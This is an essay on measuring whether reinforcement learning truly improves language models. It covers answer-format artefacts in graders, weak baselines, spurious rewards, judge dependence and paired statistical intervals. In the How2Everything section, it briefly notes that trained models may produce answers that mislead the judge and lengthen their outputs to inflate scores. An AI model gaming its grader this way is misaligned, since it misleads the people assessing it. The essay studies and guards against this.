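Human labels and preference ratings are slow to collect. A much faster check is to take the answers that the starting and trained models have already written and grade them again with a second grader that applies the same tolerant rules to both models. The answers haven't changed, so any difference between the gains measured with the two graders comes from the graders.

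In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) applied this check to models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Such models often score higher on other subjects too, which developers take as a sign that the learning transfers. Lyu asked how much of the rise comes from where the models put their answers.

### One answer in two places

In these tests, a program called an answer extractor finds the chosen option in the model's text and compares it with the correct one. One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ends with B inside an answer box, a piece of mathematical markup. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks the starting model wrong.

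Lyu's fixed extractor accepts an answer in the box or in the text, for example after "the answer is" or "Answer:". If it finds no answer, it counts the question as wrong instead of dropping it, because an extractor that could skip hard questions would raise its own accuracy. Comparing it with the original extractor gives four quantities:

*reported gain = trained accuracy − starting accuracy, under the original extractor*

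*fixed-extractor gain = trained accuracy − starting accuracy, under the fixed extractor*

*format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain*

*format share = format gain / reported gain*

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain is 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68% of the box-only gain.

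Even the 9.8-point gain is probably too high, because the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's outputs but in only seven of the trained model's. In 43 of the 56, another extractor found the correct option, usually because the model had written it on a line of its own. The gain on these outputs ranges from about 31 points to slightly below zero, depending on the extractor.

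| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last answer box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Answer box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Answer box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

### How much of the gain was format

The main study covers seven pairs of models, each made up of a public starting model and a version that developers trained directly from it with reinforcement learning. Lyu generated answers under two prompts, only one of which included an instruction to put the letter in an answer box, and scored the answers with extractors from six public repositories.

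Four of the pairs, all with about seven billion parameters, showed a clear gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the original extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share, meaning the proportion of the total original gain that disappeared with the fixed extractor, was 82%.

Differences in how often the models put their answers in a box explain most of this. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the output contained an answer box 26.6% of the time for the starting models and 58.3% of the time for the trained models. On two mathematics benchmarks, where both groups used the box at least 96% of the time, the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

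Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed an outside check. Two language models read 2,720 of the answers without being shown the correct option or which model wrote each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. The sample is too small to show whether this differs from 82%, and no person has read the answers. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for the box and 86% when it didn't.

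These percentages depend heavily on Lyu's choices. Nearly all the reported gain comes from extractors that look in the box first, and Lyu applied them mostly to benchmarks that their own repositories don't score with them. For Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the format share is 56%. The 82% also covers only comparisons in which the original extractor showed a clear gain, which tends to select cases where the extractor overstates the gain. Including every non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. For one pair and benchmark, a different prompt in a pilot gave a share of 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the main prompts.

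For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with another method, the format share was only 2.1%. Qwen2.5-32B already used the box almost every time the prompt asked for it, and the trained model rarely used it when the prompt didn't, so there was little change in format for an extractor to reward. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of seven billion parameters or fewer. But this pair also differs in training method and developer, so size may not be the reason for the low share.

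Only the study's method applies to instruction-following. Lyu wrote the prompts and generated new answers, so the study doesn't break down any published gain, and it concerns question answering after mathematics training. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how much of an instruction-following gain is due to format.

### Checking the second grader

A second grader can introduce a new error if it extracts answers less reliably from one model's outputs than from the other's. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the score from the fixed extractor fell 19 points after training. The extractor found answers in 90% of the starting model's ARC-Challenge outputs but only 68% of the trained model's, and on MMLU the rate fell from 70% to 38%. Where it found an answer, the trained model was about as accurate as the starting model (75.5% and 73.8%).

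An evaluator should therefore report how often each grader finds something to grade, separately for each model. A low rate for the original extractor can be a warning before training begins. On the non-mathematics questions, the MATH extractor found an answer in about a third of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs, while Qwen2.5-Math's own extractor found one in over 90%, so a model graded with the MATH extractor could gain many points just by moving its answers into the box.

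### Strict and loose scores from the same outputs

IFEval and IFBench already give each output a strict and a loose score. If a starting model and a trained model answer the same prompts, subtracting the gain in loose score from the gain in strict score gives a format gain in Lyu's sense.

| Prompts passed | Starting model | Trained model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 350 (70%) | 410 (82%) | 12 |
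| Loose | 380 (76%) | 415 (83%) | 7 |
| Loose only | 30 (6%) | 5 (1%) | −5 |

The strict gain is 12 points and the loose gain is 7, so the format gain is 5 points and the format share is 42% of the strict gain. Because every strict pass is also a loose pass, the format gain equals the drop in the share of answers that pass only the loose check, from 6% to 1%.

The loose score makes errors too, but the two scores disagree on only 35 answers, which a person can read in an hour or two. Suppose the reader decides that 18 of the starting model's 30 and three of the trained model's five did what the prompt asked. The starting model would then have followed 368 prompts and the trained model 413, a gain of nine points. Three of the original 12 points would be a measurement artefact, and the loose score would have removed two points too many.

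This calculation assumes that the strict and loose checks are right whenever they agree. But both can be wrong if the code tests something other than what the prompt asks. The evaluator can then correct the code and re-score the stored answers. If the prompt has to change, both models need to write new answers.

### When the format is the instruction

A score gain from a change in formatting is an artefact only if the user didn't ask for that format. If a prompt asks for a closing sentence in plain text, putting that sentence in bold breaks the instruction. The strict check should fail that answer, and a model that stops using bold has improved. If the prompt asks only for the sentence, the bold is harmless, and the same score gain is an artefact.

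In Lyu's ARC-Challenge example, the prompt asked for the letter inside an answer box, so the starting model broke an instruction whenever it left the letter in the text. Much of the 20.8-point format gain is therefore a real improvement in adherence, although the figure is misleading as a measure of knowledge. An evaluator can separate the two by reporting both the share of answers that are correct in any form and the share that use the requested form.

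*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) studies models that reason in Greek. Each prompt asks for a specific final line. The scoring program looks for that line first, searches the rest of the text only if the line is missing, and records how often it is missing. After fine-tuning on examples, a model left out the line in 24% of its answers. Reinforcement learning cut this to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement. Because the prompts requested the line, this is a real gain in adherence, and the control suggests that the reward caused it. A tolerant grader alone would have missed much of this gain.

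### Starting models that score too low

Re-scoring can only recover what a model has already written. A starting model may have written worse answers than it could have because of a poor prompt, an unsuitable sampling temperature or a token limit that cut it off. Its baseline score then understates its abilities, and training can appear to add abilities that a better setup would have revealed in the starting model.

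In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's starting scores with scores for the same models from official releases or standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the starting scores were much lower, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

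The comparison has a weakness because its scores come from different setups. A setup that raises the starting model's score might raise the trained model's score just as much, which would leave the gain unchanged. The essay therefore casts doubt on the published gains but doesn't show that they are zero. Testing both models in the better setup would settle the question, and Chandak and colleagues ask developers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that others can check.

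One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), itself provides good evidence on this point. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of which carried no information about whether an answer was correct, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They also forced the model without this training to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." The team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, used irrelevant placeholder text as the prompt.

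| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Training with a reward for correct answers | 29.1 |
| Training with a reward for certain wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Training with random rewards | 21.4 |
| Training with a reward for any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |
| Placeholder text as the prompt, no training | 19.4 |
| Answers forced to begin with the Python sentence, no training | 15.0 |

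Rewarding the model for a non-empty box recovered almost half the gain from rewarding it for correct answers. Better box placement can't explain most of that gain. When Shao and colleagues gave the box reward only to answers that didn't contain the word "python", the model stopped improving, even though it could still have learned to use the box.

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers (without being able to run it), and these answers were right far more often than the others. Training with the box reward, which concerned only format, made the model write code more often and so changed how it solved problems. A format-only reward therefore shows how much of a gain is possible without information about correctness, but not how much of the gain is due to format. Re-scoring stored outputs measures the contribution of format more directly.

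It remains unclear why such weak rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations. GRPO's cap on updates may strengthen whatever the model already does often. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it can complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of the text. Or the effect may depend on how strong the model is. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) supports the second explanation. It found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random or incorrect rewards gave at most small, unstable improvements, which the paper attributes to the model learning the format.

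The weak rewards also did little for most models outside the Qwen family, and some got worse. In a revised abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models don't necessarily reflect a real improvement in capability. A claim that a new reward improves instruction following is therefore stronger if the improvement also appears in at least one model from another family.

### Giving the starting model a better prompt

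Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with its default prompt and 64.4% with the forced Python opening. After training on correct answers, it scored about 78.5%. That is a gain of 29.1 points over the default prompt, but only 14.1 points in the fairer comparison with the forced Python opening.

The trained model should get a better prompt too, but the best prompt for one model can lower another's score. The same Python opening cut the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. One solution is to try a small set of prompts on both models and evaluate each model with the prompt that works best for it. The evaluator should choose those prompts using separate practice examples, because picking the highest of several scores on the test itself favours lucky results.

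For instruction following, the set of prompts could include one that asks the model to check every constraint before answering and one with two or three worked examples. These may help less than the Python sentence did in mathematics, since Dong and colleagues' system message about following instructions didn't help. The gain under the default prompt is worth reporting because it describes what an ordinary user would notice, and so is the gain under the best prompts, because it estimates what training adds beyond prompting.

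Better prompts can't repair every faulty baseline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the weak baselines in several papers to two software bugs, one of which silently dropped part of the data during training. The papers had compared new training methods with a standard one, and the bugs made the standard method look worse than it was. Finding this kind of error requires repeating the baseline training.

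### Evidence against a format explanation

Some gains from reinforcement learning seem to go well beyond format. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The prompt sets the number of steps, and a judge decides whether the answer contains a failure that would prevent success, such as leaving out the cooking time. Training raised the share of answers without such a failure by 10.1 to 13.2 points in three models.

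Format could have contributed, because the reward combined the judge's verdict with a check on the layout of the steps and a term for length. To test this, Chang and colleagues applied the same training to versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. Fine-tuning on examples added 3.4 to 5.4 points to every version. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version saved 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. If reinforcement learning had mainly taught layout, the early version should have gained about as much as the final one.

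Formatting errors, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, fell early in the models' initial training and then levelled off, while the judge's scores kept rising.

The evidence is persuasive but indirect. An immature model may also be slower to learn a format by trial and error, or less able to find answers that mislead the judge. The second possibility matters because the judge can be misled. Without the length term, answers grew to 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the reference instructions, and the apparent gains were large. With the term, length stayed close to the reference.

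The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same outputs. Gemini's grades are the stronger evidence, because the training judge had learned from GPT-5's labels and may have picked up its mistakes. A more direct test of format would be to give both models' stored answers the same layout, numbering and spacing without changing the wording, and have Gemini grade them again.

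## Designing a comparison that can support a claim of improvement

Regrading stored answers shows how much a gain depends on the grader, but not whether the gain would hold on other prompts, under other wordings or in another run of the same models. A comparison planned in advance can test all of these together.

The example in this section uses invented numbers. A team has trained a model on constraints, using Judge A to supply the reward. It wants to claim that the trained checkpoint (saved version of the model) follows instructions better than the starting checkpoint. The team writes 300 new prompts, each with one constraint that code can check, such as a word limit, and one that needs a judge, such as a polite tone. A prompt passes if the answer meets both. For the main score, code grades the first constraint and Judge B, from a different model family, grades the second. Both judges also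 grade every constraint for comparison.

The team applies ten templates to every prompt. Each template phrases and lays out the constraints differently. Each model answers each version three times, with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in sampling) each time. This gives 9,000 answers per model.

### What to fix before seeing any scores

Trying several options and publishing the best one inflates the measured gain, even if every option is reasonable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each option tried. If the gain varies across templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten templates will show a gain about 4.6 points above their average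 (1.54 × 3).

The team therefore writes down its prompts, templates, sampling settings, token limit, both judges' prompts and a rule for unreadable verdicts before running the comparison. It also names one main score, the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction under strict grading, and the smallest gain that would matter in practice, say three points. It picks the trained checkpoint using prompts that are not in the comparison.

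Correcting for the number of tests afterwards gives weaker protection. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, corrects for 290 tests, but states that most of these analyses were chosen after looking at the results and that the correction doesn't account for all the earlier choices.

### What to run first if money is short

| Stage | New answers | Question |
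|---|---|---|
| First template, one answer per prompt | 600 | Is there a gain? |
| Judge A grades the same answers, and people read the disagreements | 0 | Does the gain depend on the grader? |
| People compare the two models' answers without knowing which is which | 0 | Did response quality fall? |
| Nine more templates, one answer each | 5,400 | Does the gain depend on the wording? |
| Second and third answers to everything | 12,000 | How much do the results vary by chance? |

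The last stage is the first to cut because it takes two-thirds of the answers and adds the least precision, but the team shouldn't drop it altogether. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of wording effects as an upper bound that may include random variation. Repeating the answers for only 50 of the prompts would give a rough estimate of that variation and require 2,000 answers instead of 12,000.

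The plan also has to say when the team will stop. Stopping at the first favourable result makes a false claim more likely.

### From two percentages to a paired interval

With the first template and one answer per prompt, the starting model passes 81 prompts (27%) and the trained model passes 105 (35%). The gain is 8 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error, or typical size of the random error, would be:

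*standard error = √(0.27 × 0.73 / 300 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 300) = 3.76 points*

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.4 points, in each direction, so the true gain could be anywhere from under one point to more than 15.

When two models answer the same prompts, some prompts are hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each prompt, which removes this shared difficulty.

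| | Trained model passes | Trained model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model passes | 60 | 21 |
| Starting model fails | 45 | 174 |

The difference is +1 on 45 prompts, −1 on 21 and zero on the other 234, so:

*standard error = √[((45 + 21) / 300 − 0.08²) / 300] = 2.67 points*

The paired interval from the same answers is 8 ± 5.2 points, or 2.8 to 13.2. An exact McNemar test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies to pass-or-fail results, uses only the 66 prompts whose result changed. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 21 would occur less than 1% of the time.

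Published scores usually come without the counts of changed prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. At 35% on 300 prompts, this rule gives ±5.4 points, close to the ±5.2 above. The rule is only a rough guide, since a model and its trained successor may behave more alike than most pairs.

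A test has 80% power for a gain if it would detect a true gain of that size four times out of five. Here, the true gain would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.5 points, for the test to have that power. The test would miss a real three-point gain about four times out of five, so a result that isn't statistically significant is poor evidence that training did nothing. To detect a three-point gain with 80% power, the team would need about 1,900 prompts if it kept to one template and one answer per prompt.

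### Keeping each prompt's results together

With all ten templates and three answers per version, the team has 9,000 pairs of answers. Suppose the average scores are 28% and 34.5%, a gain of 6.5 points. If the 9,000 pairs were independent, the interval around that gain would be only about ±1 point.

The scores aren't independent, because the team sampled only 300 prompts. A request that is hard to fulfil in 50 words is hard under all ten templates. Scores for different constraints on the same prompt are also linked, since a one-word answer can fail both a minimum length and a requirement about tone.

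The simplest solution is to average within each prompt first, then subtract the starting model's pass rate over its 30 answers from the trained model's. In the example, the 300 differences have a standard deviation of 31.9 points, so the standard error is 31.9 / √300, or 1.84 points, and the interval is ±3.6 points.

Resampling serves the same purpose for scores that count individual constraints, where prompts may have different numbers of them. The team draws 300 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt together with all its constraints, wordings, repeated answers and grades for both models. The team recalculates the gain, repeats the process 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests to scientific agents, resamples whole tasks this way, even though three judges graded every run.

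MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, which is much like having ten wordings of each prompt. Miller found that treating each problem's versions as a cluster, rather than as independent questions, nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

For a claim about new types of constraint, the evaluator should also resample whole constraint types. IFBench's 300 prompts draw on only 58 types, and a model that has learned one type may improve on every prompt that uses it.

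### Why more prompts can't replace more wordings

The ±3.6 points apply to the average gain over these ten templates, but users will phrase their constraints in other ways. A template's effect on the gain is the same error repeated across all the prompts, so adding prompts doesn't average it out. If the gain varies across templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, one template leaves 3 points of uncertainty however many prompts it's used on. Ten templates leave 3 / √10, or about 0.95 points. Adding this to the error from the choice of prompts gives:

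*standard error = √(1.84² + 0.95²) = 2.07 points*

The gain is then 6.5 ± 4.1 points for wordings like these. A template that raises both models' scores equally leaves the gain unchanged, so it doesn't add to this error.

Messing breaks the total variance into components, so that an evaluator can predict the effect of a different design. For the gain between two models under fixed graders, a simplified version is:

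*variance of the gain = A / N + W / V + B / (N × V) + C / (N × V × R)*

*N* is the number of prompts, *V* the number of templates and *R* the number of answers to each version. *A* is the variance of the gain between prompts, *W* the variance between templates, *B* the variance from effects specific to one prompt under one template, and *C* the variance from random sampling. The table uses invented values of 0.094 for *A*, 0.06 each for *B* and *C*, and 0.0009 for *W* (3 points squared).

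| Prompts | Templates | Answers per version | Answers per model | Interval for these templates only | Interval for similar templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | ±5.2 | ±7.9 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | ±1.7 | ±6.1 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 3,000 | ±3.7 | ±4.1 |
| 600 | 5 | 1 | 3,000 | ±2.7 | ±3.8 |
| 300 | 10 | 3 | 9,000 | ±3.6 | ±4.1 |

With 3,000 prompts and one template, the interval that does not account for wording shrinks to ±1.7, but the uncertainty about similar templates is still ±6.1. Tripling the number of answers in the last row makes no visible difference to the last column. Of the designs in this table that use 3,000 answers per model, the best has 600 prompts and five templates.

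Repeated answers can help more on other tests. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found that random sampling usually contributes more error to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. Sampling may matter less on IFBench, where *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.65 and 0.99 points across five runs of two models. If the standard deviation were one point for each model, sampling would account for about 28% of the variance in the first row's narrower interval.

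To estimate the spread between templates, the team calculates the gain separately for each one. In the example, the ten gains have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, but noise alone would produce about 1.6 points even if the template had no effect on the gain. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation between templates of √(3.4² − 1.6²), or 3 points. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten templates, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 5.5 points.

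The effect of wording may be smaller than this. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording contributed 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Because one faulty template can account for most of the variance, people should check every template before running the models.

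Other results suggest that wording can affect models differently. Romanou and colleagues found that the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 5.7 points, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. Messing also estimated that the match between a model and the software around it shifts scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Changing that software alters more than rewording a prompt does, so neither figure directly supports a value of 3 points for instruction following. A pilot with the models being compared would be better evidence.

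If each prompt has its own paraphrases instead of a shared template, many wording errors differ between prompts and average out as prompts are added. The system message and layout usually stay the same across prompts, so a few versions of each would be worth testing.

A weak model can seem insensitive to wording because it fails some prompts under every wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore measures sensitivity only on examples that the model solves under at least one template. Without a similar rule, training that turns constant failure into occasional success could look like a loss of reliability.

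### Testing whether the gain depends on the grader

The choice of judge can strongly affect a single score. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), when only one judge grades, consistent differences in how high judges score account for over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores. When measuring a gain between two models, the main danger is that the judge treats them differently. Messing's framework doesn't yet measure that difference, so it has to be tested separately.

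On the first template, the gain is 12 points if Judge A's verdicts replace Judge B's in the main score, and 8 points with Judge B. The two intervals would overlap widely, which might suggest that the judges agree. But both graded the same answers, so the right calculation compares them within each prompt:

*grader difference = (trained − starting, with Judge A) − (trained − starting, with Judge B)*

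Suppose the grader difference is +1 on 21 prompts, −1 on nine and zero on the other 270. The average is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the team used more templates and repeated answers, it would average the grader difference within each prompt before calculating the interval.

This test can't show which judge is right. Finding out requires human labels for the 30 prompts where the difference isn't zero and for a sample of the rest, and a comparison of the judges' verdicts on the word limits with the code's.

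An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the judges agree. If the difference between the gains they measure were 1 ± 3.5 points, as much as 4.5 points of the gain could depend on the judge. The team should set a margin in advance, such as three points, and claim that the gain doesn't depend on which of these judges is used only if the whole interval lies within that margin of zero.

When Lyu scored identical outputs with several answer extractors, the largest and smallest measured gains for the same models, benchmark and prompt differed by a median of 15 points.

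A judge's verdicts also vary randomly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores for single answers was noise within the same question. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of prompts, but it makes individual verdicts unreliable. Greedy decoding makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Several answers don't replace several training runs

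These intervals apply to two particular checkpoints, which may be enough for a developer choosing which one to release. But a claim that the training method works also requires several training runs, because another run could produce a better or worse model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* treats training runs as the unit of replication and notes that 200 evaluation questions don't provide 200 independent runs.

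A permutation test on paired runs calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five pairs, even an improvement in all five gives a two-sided probability of 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six pairs, an improvement in all six gives 3.1%.

Repeating each evaluation can't make up for too few attempts at improvement. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured 27 attempts to improve the software around a model, and the changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points. The average change would have to be about 6.4 to 6.7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Unlimited repeats of each evaluation would lower that threshold only to about 5.9 points.

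Averaging scores over nearby checkpoints takes less compute and makes it clearer which training run did better. In Wang's comparison of two runs on a coding benchmark, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the gain from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. However, this doesn't show whether the same method would do better if the training were repeated.

### What model reports disclose

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its open models, gives the sampling temperature, token limit and other settings for IFEval. Its settings table lists the metric only as "Custom", so readers can't tell from it whether the score is strict or loose. The report also measures how much each benchmark's scores vary between runs. For IFEval, the standard deviation is 0.88 points, averaged over 14 models with three runs each, but the results tables don't include intervals.

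Longer reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench. If these scores are percentages of 541 and 300 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the gains are about ±3.3 and ±7.7 points, even without the narrowing that comes from pairing results by prompt, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either gain. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1 over the same training, so response quality may be a bigger concern than chance.

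*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The standard deviation is 0.9 points on IFEval-Ar, its instruction-following test. *Jais 3* runs most models with the settings their developers recommend, while *Olmo 3* uses one standard configuration for all models. The recommended settings are closer to normal use, but a single configuration removes differences in settings that could affect a comparison.

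*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a paper on a training method, is clearer about the score. It reports prompt-level strict accuracy for IFEval and IFBench, lists the sampling settings and defines ± as the standard deviation across runs. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) also defines its ±, as variation between repeated evaluations.

These figures cover only part of the total uncertainty. A standard deviation of 0.9 points measures how much a score varies when the same model answers the same prompts again. It leaves out the error from the choice of prompts, which is much larger on a small benchmark. *ComplexIF* (2026) gives a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points for a score near 45% on IFBench's 300 prompts. Messing reports that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling attempts at each problem, and warns there that these intervals can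 be too narrow.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how ten runs per model made a noisy coding evaluation stable. Repeated runs would also make an IFEval score more stable, but every run would use the same prompts with the same wording.

To support a claimed gain, a report should at least give the difference, its paired interval and how many prompts each model passed that the other failed. For the first template in the example, that would be "+8.0 points (95% interval 2.8 to 13.2), 45 gained, 21 lost, one wording". If the report also included the stored answers and grades, readers could run most of the other checks themselves.

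### Reading a published gain

| What is missing | Distortion this permits | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring formula | The two scores may use different rules, or formatting may inflate a strict score | Strict and loose scores for both models, by prompt and by constraint |
| The score of the model from which training started | The gain may include other training, or leave some out | A test of that exact checkpoint |
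| The starting model's prompt and token limit | A poor setup may make the starting model look worse than it is | Both models under a shared setup, and each with its best prompt, chosen on other examples |
| Results under other wordings | The gain may be specific to one template | The average gain over about ten templates, with its spread |
| The grader's identity, or any grader besides the training grader | The grader's mistakes may count as adherence | An unrelated grader's verdicts on the same answers, with human labels where the graders disagree |
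| An interval, or an explanation of ± | Chance may explain the gain, or a reader may take variation between runs for the total error | A paired interval that keeps each prompt's results together |
| The number of training runs | One lucky run may look like a better method | At least six matched pairs of runs |
| The number of checkpoints, prompts and graders tried | The published result may be the best of many | A plan fixed in advance, or a new test on unused prompts |
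| The overlap between training and test constraints | Practice on the test's own constraints may look like general skill | A separate score for constraint types absent from training |
| A measure of response quality | Answers may meet the constraints but serve the request worse | A blind comparison of both models' answers using the full prompt |
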